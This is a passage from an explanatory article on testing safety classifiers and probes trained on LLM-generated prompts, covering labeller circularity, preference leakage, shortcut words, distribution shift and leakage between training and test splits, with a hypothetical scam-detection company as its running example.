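or 77% of texts. This is almost exactly what McKenzie and colleagues found, so their result is compatible with GPT-4o being a more reliable labeller than either annotator.

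This check is still fairly weak evidence. With so few texts, the margins of error are about 14 percentage points for agreement between annotators and 9 for agreement with GPT-4o. The annotators were the study's main contributors, who had decided what "high-stakes" should mean, and other people's labels might have matched GPT-4o's less often. The evaluation datasets also contained only texts that GPT-4o had classed as clear, so the check doesn't cover ambiguous ones.

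Agreement was much lower on Aya Redteaming, a dataset of prompts written to elicit harmful behaviour, many of which depend on cultural knowledge. The annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 75% of texts and with each other on 58%, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. A classifier's score on such a dataset depends heavily on whose labels are used.

### One labeller for training and testing

Random errors in test labels usually lower a good classifier's score, but when the same model labels both the training and test sets, its errors can raise the score of a bad classifier.

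Suppose the company's judge labels all requests for fake charity appeals "harmless" because it doesn't recognise the appeals as scams. The test set has 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, and 20 of the harmful ones are requests for these appeals, so the judge labels 180 prompts harmful and 220 harmless. A classifier trained on the judge's labels passes all 20 requests, and the test counts this as correct. A better classifier flags them, and the test counts 20 false positives. This adds 9 percentage points to the better classifier's false positive rate, so the company would choose the worse one.

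McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned to copy GPT-4o's interpretation of high stakes, because GPT-4o labelled both their training and test data. They defend the labels with the check against people and a comparison with data on deceptive behaviour by Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison is the weaker defence, because the stakes scores rose with deception in two datasets, showed no clear relationship with it in two others and fell with it in a fifth.

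Asking people to review a model's labels doesn't make the labels independent of the model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 annotators label the themes of passages from community conversations. Annotators who received suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 largely adopted them, so their overall mix of labels differed from that of annotators who worked without suggestions. LLMs also scored higher when they were evaluated against the labels made with suggestions. On the main dataset, annotators took longer with suggestions (66 to 91 seconds per passage) than without (54 seconds), although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

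Annotators should therefore label test prompts before they see a model's answer. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a paper on search systems, also recommends using human annotators to guard against "circularity", where the same LLM evaluator influences both a system's training and its test.

If people aren't available, a judge from a different model family is probably better than a second prompt to the same model. In *SynthAVE*, a panel of three models from different families was 91.8% accurate, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. The difference is small, and models from different families can still share mistakes.

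### Preference leakage

A model's scores can also be inflated because the LLM judging it is related to the LLM that generated its training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this problem preference leakage, in a paper of the same name, and call the trained model a "student". They count the judge and the generator as related if they are the same model, if one was built from the other or its output, or if they belong to the same family.

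In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate student model on each set of answers, once starting from Mistral 7B and once from Qwen 2.5 14B. The students then answered questions from two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and all three LLMs judged which of two students had answered better.

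The researchers measured how much better each student did with its own judge. Let w_ij be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of generator i. For generators i and j,

leakage score = ½ [ (w_ii − a_i) / a_i + (w_jj − a_j) / a_j ]

where a_i is the average of w_ii and w_ij, and a_j is the average of w_jj and w_ji. For example, if each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins, each student averages 50% across the two judges and the leakage score is 20%.

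For the Mistral students, the preference leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern, with scores of 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. So preference leakage can be large, but it isn't universal. Both pairs with high scores include Gemini, so the evidence is narrower than six comparisons might suggest.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between generator and judge, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

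| Relationship between generator and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator fine-tuned on the judge's output, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator fine-tuned on the judge's output, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

The score also rose with the share of generated data in the training set, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which the effect disappeared. The effect was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on subjective ones.

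Much of the effect seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting habits instead lowered it to 9.8%. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked. But BERT, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

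These numbers don't apply directly to safety classifiers. Li and colleagues' judges compared two pieces of writing, and a judge can favour writing that resembles its own. A safety classifier outputs a label or a score, which has no style to favour, so most of the mechanism behind the 23.6% is missing when a developer tests a classifier on labelled prompts.

The problem of the shared labeller does carry over, so a classifier is marked correct when it copies the labeller's mistakes. Li and colleagues didn't measure how much this adds to a classifier's score. The effect is probably largest for vague categories, much as preference leakage was stronger on subjective questions, and smallest for prompts that nearly everyone would label the same way.

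### Words that give away the label

Even when every label is correct, a classifier can rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the dataset but not in real use. For example, the generator might begin most scam requests with the same phrase.

A simple way to look for word shortcuts is to train a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order. On the high-stakes training data of McKenzie and colleagues, such a classifier was 88.9% accurate, even though the texts came in matched pairs. Words such as "safety", "crisis" and "emergency" pointed to high stakes, while "minor", "simple", "delightful" and "whiskers" (presumably from texts about pets) pointed to low stakes. A probe could therefore score well on similar texts from vocabulary alone. Some of these words are reasonable evidence, since emergencies often are high-stakes, so the result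 doesn't show that the data is mostly shortcuts.

The researchers found signs that their probe responded to particular words. When someone asked if it was wrong to have picked up a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, the probe classified the message as high-stakes, but without the word "emergency" it classified the message as low-stakes. The phrase "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score in a dangerous situation. The probe could also fail on requests that used ethical language for unethical ends, such as a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering".

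McKenzie and colleagues also trained a classifier on word frequencies alone. It did much worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets, so the probe had learned more than a list of words. A few striking failures can show that a classifier uses a shortcut, but not how often it relies on one.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on public datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but a basic classifier that counted words and short phrases was also 84% to 100% accurate, and usually more than 95%.

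The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the prompts while keeping the structure of each sentence, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of the resulting prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased these prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned how harmful requests are phrased in these datasets, though rephrasing may also have made the prompts more like the harmless training examples in other ways. In a further test, the probes flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

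The scam company could run the same kind of test by replacing the scam in its harmful prompts with something innocent and keeping the rest of the wording. If the classifier still flags a request for a text message that reminds customers of a bank's opening hours, it has probably learned the phrasing rather than the scam.

Training on generated data doesn't always make models rely more on shortcuts. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, studied a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A known shortcut is to answer yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. Among examples where the answer was yes, 3.9% of the generated ones and 1.6% of the original ones fitted this pattern. Yet further training on the generated examples didn't consistently make models use the shortcut more. Accuracy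 on the cases designed to expose the shortcut fell towards zero only when the researchers selected generated examples so that the pattern predicted the answer perfectly. Their generator had trained on nearly 400,000 original examples, so it may have copied them more faithfully than a generator that works from a few seed examples.

### When the text names its own category

A generator may repeat a label from its instructions in the text it writes. If the scam company tells it to write "a request for a phishing message", many of the prompts may contain the word "phishing", which a real scammer doesn't need to use.

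In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) measured how often LLMs write label names into the texts they generate. They used a dataset of patents on assistive technology with 64 labels, such as "Cochlear Implants", and had six LLMs generate texts for given labels. Depending on the LLM, 79% to 91% of the generated texts mentioned at least one of the 64 label names, whether or not it was the right label for that text, compared with 50% of real patents.

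Label names in the generated texts explained little of the benefit from adding those texts. With 165 real patents for training, adding generated texts raised the F1 score of a classifier called BERT-for-Patents from 0.120 to 0.702 on real test patents. Masking the label names in all the texts reduced the score only to 0.654. In another test, the researchers used the same generator to produce new texts without label names in the instructions. The score fell from 0.693 to 0.593, which is 86% of the original. The labels whose names the generators overused most were also not the ones on which the classifier improved most.

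The result is reassuring, with some limits. The masking didn't cover synonyms, and the generator still received example patents that contained other clues to the label. A second classifier, ModernBERT, lost more when the label names were removed from the instructions. Its score fell from 0.622 to 0.417, even after the researchers corrected a numerical fault that had made the drop look far worse. The test patents were also real, so a classifier couldn't raise its score by picking up habits peculiar to the generators, as it could on generated test texts.

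A generator can also leave traces beyond single words. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, showed that an outsider can often tell whether a classifier for film reviews, news topics or spam has trained on generated text. Classifiers trained on generated text tend to be more confident about it than about real text, and the method uses this difference. With 200 queries, it was correct about 87% of the time on average. The same tendency could lead the scam company to set its threshold too high. If harmful prompts from the generator score 0.95 and real ones only 0.7, a threshold of 0.8 would seem to work in development but miss most real scams.

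### Measuring variety

The simplest measures of variety compare words. Jaccard similarity divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"Write a text from a bank asking for a PIN" and "Write a text from a bank asking for a password" contain nine different words between them and share seven, so their similarity is 0.78. "Draft an SMS that gets customers to reveal their passcode" asks for almost the same thing but shares no words with either request, so its similarity to both is 0. Lago and colleagues filtered their generated texts with an approximation of this measure and a threshold of 0.4, and also removed texts that were too similar to the human-written examples. Two related measures for whole datasets also miss paraphrases like this one. They are distinct-n, the share of n-word sequences that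 are different from one another, and self-BLEU, which measures how much each text overlaps with the rest.

Measures based on embeddings can catch rewordings. Yousefiramandi and Cooney used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare generated texts with real ones. If k is a measure of similarity between two embeddings, x and x′ are generated texts, and y and y′ are real ones, then

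MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

MMD is near zero when the two sets have similar distributions. It rises if the generated texts are too similar to each other, which increases the first term, or too different from the real ones, which decreases the last average. A single MMD value doesn't distinguish between these two problems.

A developer can also train a classifier to separate real texts from generated ones. With equal numbers of each, an accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no usable difference. A high accuracy is harder to interpret, because the difference might be a missing topic or just the generator's habit of ending every prompt with a full stop.

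Synthetic texts that are closer to real text do not always train better classifiers. In the patent study, paraphrases of real patents were closer to real text than freely generated texts were, with an MMD of 0.028 compared with 0.071. With only 165 real patents, however, the free texts produced far better classifiers, and the correlation between MMD and improvement across generators and methods was +0.95. This was mainly because there were 50 to 70 times as many free texts as paraphrases. With 1,409 real patents, the correlation was −0.73, so texts closer to real text tended to give larger improvements.

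Without real prompts, the scam company can only measure how much its generated prompts differ from one another.

### What helps

Mixing in real examples has the clearest support. Yousefiramandi and Cooney kept the total size of the training set fixed and varied the share of real patents. When they needed more than 165 real patents, they repeated the ones they had. These are the resulting F1 scores:

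| Training data | BERT-for-Patents | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Real patents only, repeated | 0.678 | 0.354 |
| 20–30% real, the rest generated | 0.704 | 0.519 |
| Generated texts only | 0.290 | 0.183 |

Both classifiers did best when trained on the mixture and worst when trained on generated texts alone. A later run of ModernBERT on generated texts alone reached 0.274, which doesn't change the order. For BERT-for-Patents, repeating the real patents worked almost as well as adding generated ones, so most of the jump from 0.120 to 0.702 came from training on more examples rather than from new content.

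Other remedies were less effective. Choosing the most varied example patents for the generator's instructions raised the score from 0.693 to 0.702. Adding more paraphrases of the 165 patents lowered BERT-for-Patents' score from 0.136 with a tenth of the paraphrases to 0 with all of them. Paraphrasing 781 real patents reached 0.763, the best result at that size, so the method seems to need enough originals. It's hard to say whether the scam company's 200 seeds would be enough, since its classifier has only two labels to learn instead of 64.

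A few real examples can also help with safety data. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 examples from the intended setting to the training data noticeably improved their probes. A few dozen real requests collected after launch may improve the company's classifier more than another thousand generated ones.

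## What makes a test in-distribution or out-of-distribution

A test is in-distribution if its prompts come from the same process as the training prompts. The usual formal definition, given for example in the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), calls test data out-of-distribution when inputs X and labels Y have a different joint distribution than in training:

P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y)

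Almost any test set is out-of-distribution if the term only requires that its prompts be distributed differently from the training prompts. That definition covers a test set with slightly longer prompts as well as one in another language about other crimes. The term therefore means little unless the developer says which part of the process that produced the prompts changed.

### The process as a chain

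A synthetic dataset comes from a chain of five steps. The developer draws a seed s and chooses an instruction t, and the generator writes a prompt x. A filter then keeps or discards the prompt, and a labeller gives it a label y. If the choice of instruction doesn't depend on the seed, the probability of finding x with label y in the finished dataset is proportional to

Σ P(s) × P(t) × G(x | s, t) × F(x) × L(y | x, s)

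where the sum runs over all seeds and instructions. P(s) and P(t) are how often the developer uses each seed and instruction, G is the chance that the generator writes x from them, F is the chance that x passes the filter, and L is the chance that it gets the label y. A judged label depends on the text x, while an assigned label depends only on the seed s.

If the scam company runs the whole chain again with the same settings, the new batch has the same distribution as the old one. If it switches to another generator, G changes. If it stops discarding prompts with doubtful labels, F changes, and if its staff take over the labelling from an LLM, L changes. A batch made after any of these changes would be out-of-distribution, and a classifier could do well on one such batch and badly on another.

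Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that researchers may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on out-of-distribution data in general. They distinguish four kinds of such data and offer a template for stating which shift a study covers. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that learn by trial and error, where the label "out-of-distribution" doesn't specify whether the starting conditions, the observations or the rewards changed.

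The standard names for distribution shifts can be confusing. In a covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the probability of each label for a given text, stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, uses "label shift" to mean a change in P(Y), but *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of research on language processing, uses it to mean a change in P(Y | X).

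The most common mistake, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*, is to name a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable is stable. A new generator can change the accuracy of the labels as well as the texts. Suppose the company uses assigned labels, and the old generator softened 10% of the harmful requests into harmless ones while the new one softens 30%. The softened requests are still labeled "harmful", so a flawless classifier's measured true positive rate would fall from 90% to 70%. The company might conclude that the classifier depends on the old generator's style, when the drop actually comes from the incorrect labels.

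### What each test withholds

The company can order its possible tests by what it withholds from training:

| Withheld | Example | What a good score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 400 of the 2,000 prompts, chosen at random | The classifier can handle more variations on the seeds behind its training data |
| Seeds | 40 of the 200 seeds, with all their prompts | It can handle new requests of the kinds the staff thought of |
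| Harm categories | Every prompt about romance scams | It can catch a type of scam that its training data lacks |
| Instruction templates | Every prompt written under an instruction to sound urgent | It doesn't depend on the tone or format that the instructions asked for |
| Generator | Prompts that another LLM writes from the same seeds | It doesn't depend on one generator's habits |
| Synthetic source | Requests from real users | It works on text that no generator wrote |

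Withholding random rows gives an in-distribution test. Withholding random seeds does too, because the training and test seeds are both random draws from what the staff wrote. This second test is stricter, since no seed family appears in both sets. A test becomes out-of-distribution when the company chooses what to withhold by some property, such as the type of scam.

Tests further down the table aren't always harder. How hard it is to catch a withheld category, for instance, depends a lot on what remains in training. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, removed four randomly chosen harm categories from the WildGuard training data and trained their classifier, which has 86 million parameters, on the rest. These are its F1 scores on test prompts from the four categories:

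| Category | Trained on all categories | Trained without these four |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| False or misleading information | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 0.899 | 0.889 |
| Copyright violations | 0.873 | 0.622 |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the classifier learned general signs of unsafe requests, not just the words of each topic. That fits three of the four results, but similar categories in the training data may also have helped. Another category about misinformation remained there, for example, while no remaining category was obviously similar to copyright. WildGuard assigns these categories only to unsafe prompts, so if each score covers one category's prompts alone, there can be no false positives. An F1 of 0.622 would then mean that the classifier caught 45% of the copyright prompts, down from 77%, which is a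 larger drop than the one in F1.

If the scam company withholds romance scams from the training data but leaves in fake charity appeals and messages from fake relatives in trouble, the test is easy, because all three play on the recipient's feelings. The company could make the test harder by withholding all three.

In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) studied detectors that separate LLM-written text from human-written text, changing the prompting strategy, the LLM and the type of text one at a time. They used six prompting strategies to have seven LLMs write counterparts to human-written abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions. They then trained a separate detector for every combination of prompting strategy, LLM and type of text.

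Detectors were nearly perfect when nothing changed between training and testing. Changing the prompting strategy usually had little effect, but accuracy fell to 80–89% when either the training or the test text came from the strategy that included three human-written examples. Most changes of generator also had little effect, although detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text from Llama. Accuracy fell most when the type of text changed. Detectors trained on abstracts had accuracy as low as 57% on news, where guessing would give 50%.

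The size of these drops doesn't carry over to safety classifiers, because a detector relies on the traces a generator leaves, while a safety classifier should ignore them. The scam company could still copy the method. If it changes one link and keeps the rest fixed, it knows where to look for the cause of a drop in the score.

A test on real requests can't isolate the cause in this way, because it removes the seeds, the instructions and the generator all at once. According to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, experimenters have the most precise control over generated data and can't control the differences between natural datasets. The review also found many studies that assumed a shift between training and test data without checking for one.

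Two datasets with different names can still overlap. Islam and Surdeanu trained on WildGuard and used another safety dataset, AEGIS2.0, as an out-of-domain test. They compared the words of each test prompt with those of every training prompt. For 58% of the AEGIS2.0 prompts, the closest match had a Jaccard similarity below 0.3, but for 10.2% it was at least 0.9, meaning those prompts had almost the same words as a training prompt.

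### Topics, generators and translations

Suppose the company writes new seeds about fake job offers and gives them to the same generator. The resulting test is out-of-distribution in its topics but in-distribution in its generator. A classifier that has learned only the generator's usual opening phrase could still do well on it.

This could plausibly happen through either openings or word choice. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that identifies which LLM wrote a text. It did better than chance from the first few tokens alone, and shuffling the words of a text hardly reduced its accuracy. But what a classifier learns about a generator from one kind of text may not help on another. The accuracy of Xia and colleagues' detectors collapsed when the text changed from abstracts to news, even though the generator stayed the same.

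The company could instead keep its topics and have another LLM write the prompts. This would expose a classifier that relies on the first generator's characteristic phrases, but it might not expose one that relies on patterns LLMs share. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions. On answers from five other LLMs to questions from the same dataset, one detector had an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.993. On a different question dataset, another detector's AUROC fell to between 0.499 and 0.607, whichever LLM had written the answers.

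The high scores suggest that LLM writing shares many features that human writing lacks. If LLMs also phrase scam requests in similar ways, a classifier could pass a test on text from a second generator and still fail on messages written by people. The second generator should at least come from a different model family. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, could tell apart even different adaptations of the same base model, so a fine-tuned version of the original generator counts as a change, but probably a small one.

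Translated tests are harder to classify. If the company translates its 400 test prompts into German, only the language changes. A good score would show that the classifier can handle German versions of requests that the staff thought of in English, but real German-speaking users may ask for other scams, involving other banks and delivery firms. If the English originals are in the training set, the translations are also semantic duplicates of training prompts, which makes the test easier than it looks.

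Translation also adds the translator's habits to the text, and it probably doesn't remove the generator's traces. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* reports that the model that wrote a text could still be identified at well above chance after the text was summarised, and Modarres and colleagues found that paraphrasing weakened the traces without removing them. The company could have the generator write in German from the start, which would avoid the translator's habits but not the generator's traces.

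### The high-stakes probes on new text

McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on texts from their generated dataset with one tone, length, style or language and tested it on texts from the same dataset with the others. For example, a probe trained only on English texts could be tested on Hindi ones. They report that none of these changes significantly affected accuracy.

The matched pairs in the dataset probably help explain this result, because they kept tone, length, style and language from predicting the stakes. But the probe could still be relying on particular words, since "emergency" can suggest high stakes in both angry and casual texts. Transfer between languages is better evidence against this, because the English word rarely appears in Hindi texts. However, an LLM may represent a word and its translation with similar activations, so the same shortcut could work in both languages.

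The lengths also ranged only from about 20 to 200 words, so the result doesn't conflict with the failure on long prompts that Kramár and colleagues found in their work on cyberattacks. They conclude that robustness to distribution shifts remains difficult for both probes and LLM classifiers.

For the harder test, McKenzie and colleagues used six existing datasets. The probe's mean AUROC was about 0.916 on these, compared with more than 0.99 on the generated test set. This means it misranked about 8 in 100 pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes texts, up from fewer than 1 in 100. A developer who had seen only the generated test set would have underestimated the error rate at least eightfold.

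The probe's AUROC was 0.95 on conversations that contained harmful requests and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming. On social media posts about mental health, the probe did worse than every LLM it was compared with. It raised false alarms on short remarks without context, such as "What's the schedule?" On ToolACE, a dataset about using software tools, it missed cases where the stakes depended on the setting. For example, looking up a stock price is routine for most users, but not for a financial company that trades on the answer.

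At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes texts, and detection was low on every dataset except a collection of medical reports. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the LLMs they tested could be used alone when a false alarm directly affects a user. They suggest using a probe as a first filter, where false positive rates of 20% to 40% are acceptable, and sending the texts it flags to a stronger classifier.

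McKenzie and colleagues report that, on the four datasets that had a development set, adding 32 labelled examples from the target setting raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it to more than 0.97. So most of the drop on these datasets came from a mismatch with the training data that a modest number of examples could fix. If the texts had been too hard for a probe, the extra examples would have helped much less. However, some of the gain may come from learning the peculiarities of each dataset, and a probe trained on examples from the target setting no longer faces the same out-of-distribution test.

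### Measuring the shift

To show how far the six datasets were from the training data, McKenzie and colleagues measured three properties of each:

| Test set | Content | Token divergence | Mean length in tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated test set | GPT-4o's texts | 0.02 | 99 | 10.4 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with harmful requests | 1.77 | 276 | 6.3 |
| ToolACE | Use of software tools | 2.11 | 804 | 7.1 |
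| MT Samples | Medical reports | 1.76 | 785 | 8.3 |
| MTS Dialog | Doctor–patient conversations | 2.50 | 328 | 6.0 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 1.81 | 170 | 13.2 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour | 0.82 | 23 | 15.0 |

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how often each token occurs in the test set and in the training set:

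KL = Σ P_test(w) × log( P_test(w) / P_train(w) )

The sum covers the 5,000 most frequent tokens. The result is zero if every token is equally common in both sets, and it rises when the test set often uses tokens that are rare in training. With natural logarithms, a token that made up 1% of the test set and 0.1% of the training set would add 0.01 × ln 10 = 0.023, which is more than the whole divergence of the generated test set.

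Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to an LLM, here Llama-3.3-70B, and lower values mean the text is more predictable. It doesn't directly compare the text with the training data. The generated test set is in the middle of the range, with some external datasets more predictable to Llama and others less.

These figures are good evidence that the external datasets differ from the generated one, but they don't measure how hard each dataset is. Aya Redteaming has the lowest divergence of the six, at 0.82, yet the probe's AUROC was lower there (0.90) than on Anthropic HH-RLHF (0.95), where the divergence was more than twice as high. Human annotators also agreed least on Aya Redteaming, and token counts can't capture that kind of difficulty.

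Divergence counts every difference in vocabulary, whether or not it matters for the label. Medical reports contain many words that are rare elsewhere, but a severe injury may be just as easy to recognise in a report as in a chat message. Similarly, a large shift in activations may not affect a linear probe. If the probe's score before conversion to a probability is w·a + b, where w is its weight vector and a is the average activation, then new text that shifts the average by d changes the score by w·d. A large shift has no effect if it is perpendicular to w, but even a small shift along w can change the classification.

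In studies of image classifiers, the size of a shift did not reliably predict whether the classifier would be right. In *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift* (2026), nearly 40% of the correctly classified test images had large shifts in their activations but only small shifts in the patterns behind the decision. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) reports two sets of altered images that were almost equally far from the originals (223.4 and 224.0 on one measure of distance), but the classifier was 61% accurate on one set and 47% on the other.

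Evidence from language tasks is mixed on whether differences in word use predict how much performance a model loses in a new domain. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023), these differences had almost no correlation with the loss on five of seven tasks for fine-tuned models, and the highest correlation was 0.53. The difference in inherent difficulty between the two domains was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.98. But *Domain Divergences* (2020), which covers 130 domain changes, found that measures based on word use reliably indicated the loss. Its three tasks were labelling parts of speech, finding names and judging sentiment, all of which depend heavily on individual words. Sentiment was also one of the two tasks where the 2023 study found a moderate correlation.

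Measuring how training and test texts differ in their linguistic features may not explain why accuracy drops between datasets. Xia and colleagues compared 80 features, such as verb tense and pronoun use, and no single feature explained the drop after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

The scam company can use a distance to check that a test set is different, but it has to run the classifier to find out how hard the set is. With 40,000 prompts from the same generator instead of 400, the company would know the error rate on generated prompts more precisely, but it would be no more certain how far that rate is from the error rate on real requests.

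### How well the probes generalised

McKenzie and colleagues consider the distribution shift in their tests much larger than in earlier work on probes. They argue that their probes generalised well because the results still matched those of medium-sized LLMs. They developed the probes without two of the six datasets, Mental Health and Aya Redteaming. A probe on Gemma-3-27B had a mean AUROC of 0.913 and one on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had 0.887, so the result didn't depend on one large model.

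For a rough comparison, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reported an average AUROC of 0.783 for ordinary probes on shifts between BeaverTails and ToxicChat, two public safety datasets. The task and labels were different, so this doesn't prove that McKenzie and colleagues' training data was better, but it suggests that 0.916 is respectable for a probe on unfamiliar data. McKenzie and colleagues make a strong case for using their probe to rank texts by stakes, but a much weaker one for using it to block them.

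The external test data also included LLM-generated text. McKenzie and colleagues describe the external data as human-generated, but they list ToolACE as synthetic, so for that dataset the probe was trained on one kind of generated text and tested on another. Anthropic HH-RLHF is also partly machine-written, because it consists of conversations between people and an LLM.

More importantly, GPT-4o filtered and labelled the external texts much as it had the training data. The mean AUROC of 0.916 therefore measures how well the probe reproduces GPT-4o's judgement on texts that GPT-4o found clear. Human labels for a few hundred of the same texts would show how much the result depends on the labeller.

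## Leakage between training and test splits

The scam company has 2,000 generated prompts, ten from each seed, and wants to train on 80% of them and test on the other 400 (leaving out the development set for simplicity). Shuffling individual prompts to make this split would be a mistake, because prompts from the same seed would end up in both sets.

A test prompt has no relative in training only if all nine of its relatives also landed in the test set. Each has a chance of about 0.2 of landing there, so the probability is about

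0.2⁹ ≈ 0.0000005

or 5 in 10 million. In practice, all 400 test prompts will have relatives in training, 7.2 each on average. Smaller families don't help much. With only two prompts per seed, 80% of test prompts would still have their one relative in training.

All ten prompts in a family also share their seed's label. If the training set contains a request for a text about a frozen bank account, labeled harmful, a classifier can label a similar test prompt correctly by matching it to that request, without having learned anything about scams in general.

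### Leakage without copying

Related examples can cause leakage even when they don't look alike. In *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) had an LLM write 4,275 pairs of short Java snippets, one with a bug and one with it fixed, using one or two real bugs as examples for each pair. They trained classifiers on the generated code to tell buggy versions from fixed ones, then tested them on the 170 real pairs that had supplied the examples.

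Leakage accounted for most of the apparent skill of one classifier, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its AUROC was 0.83 when its training data included code descended from the test bugs. When the researchers removed all descendants of a bug before testing on that bug, the AUROC fell to 0.57, or 0.59 if the classifier also received the type of error.

The smaller training set left after removing descendants doesn't explain the drop. A training set cut to about the same size (2,720 pairs) with the descendants left in still gave an AUROC of 0.81. The generator hadn't copied its examples either. The highest Jaccard similarity between generated and real code, measured on five-token sequences, was 0.448.

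Eslamloo and Roy no longer have the individual predictions behind the 0.83, so nobody can recompute it. Code is also very different from scam requests, but the company used the same set-up, in which an LLM writes new items from a few real ones.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports that a classifier reached 100% accuracy on a random split in which 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Accuracy fell to 75.5% when most of the test attacks came from three types absent from training. Leakage probably doesn't account for all of that drop, since unfamiliar types of attack can be harder to detect even without leakage.

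### What a search for similar text misses

A developer who suspects leakage might search for test prompts that resemble training prompts and delete them. Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*. Their dataset has 262,276 Reddit records in four categories. Of these, 149,195 are original posts and the other 113,081 are altered copies that enlarge the three smaller categories. The copies were made without a language model, by replacing some words with synonyms or deleting them at random.

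The researchers first split the records at random, with 80% for training and 26,228 records for testing. They then ran a standard search for overlapping sequences of five words, which flagged 29.1% of the test records as having a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 to a training record.

Next, they traced each altered copy to its original and grouped each original with its copies as a family. They found that 50.2% of the test records had a family member in the training set, as did 30.0% of the test records that the search had not flagged.

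| Category | Original posts | Altered copies | Test records with a relative in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 5,210 | 34,790 | 99.5% |
| Depression | 16,209 | 43,791 | 94.7% |
| Schizophrenia | 500 | 34,500 | 100% |
| Suicidal ideation | 127,276 | 0 | 0% |

The overall figure of 50.2% understates the leakage, because nearly half of the test records belong to a category without copies. In the other three categories combined, 97.5% of the test records had a related record in the training split.

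Nearly all the test records the search flagged (7,576 of 7,622) had a relative in training, but it found only 58% of the 13,164 test records that had one. LLM rewrites would probably be harder to find, because an LLM can change nearly every word. At a threshold of 0.8, a search like this would have found nothing in Eslamloo and Roy's data.

The dataset didn't record which post each copy came from, so Boulila and colleagues matched each copy to the most similar original in the same category. The median similarity was above 0.98 in every category, where 1 is the maximum. This method may sometimes have picked the wrong one of two near-identical posts, but the totals are probably about right.

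The leak seems to have raised scores for schizophrenia substantially. Boulila and colleagues report an F1 close to 1 when copies of the 500 originals were in both the training and test splits, and 0.62 to 0.77 when they were not. The size of the drop is uncertain because they don't give the exact leaky score and the clean one comes from only 75 test posts.

They also cite a study that measured the effect on several classifiers. Hammad and Rababah (2026), in *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, worked with long Reddit posts. A common procedure cuts each post into chunks, duplicates chunks from the rarer categories, and then splits everything at random. Chunks of one post, or exact copies of one chunk, can then fall on both sides. Hammad and Rababah compared this with splitting the posts first and duplicating only training chunks. These are the F1 scores,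 averaged over six categories:

| Classifier | Chunks split at random | Posts split first |
|---|---|---|
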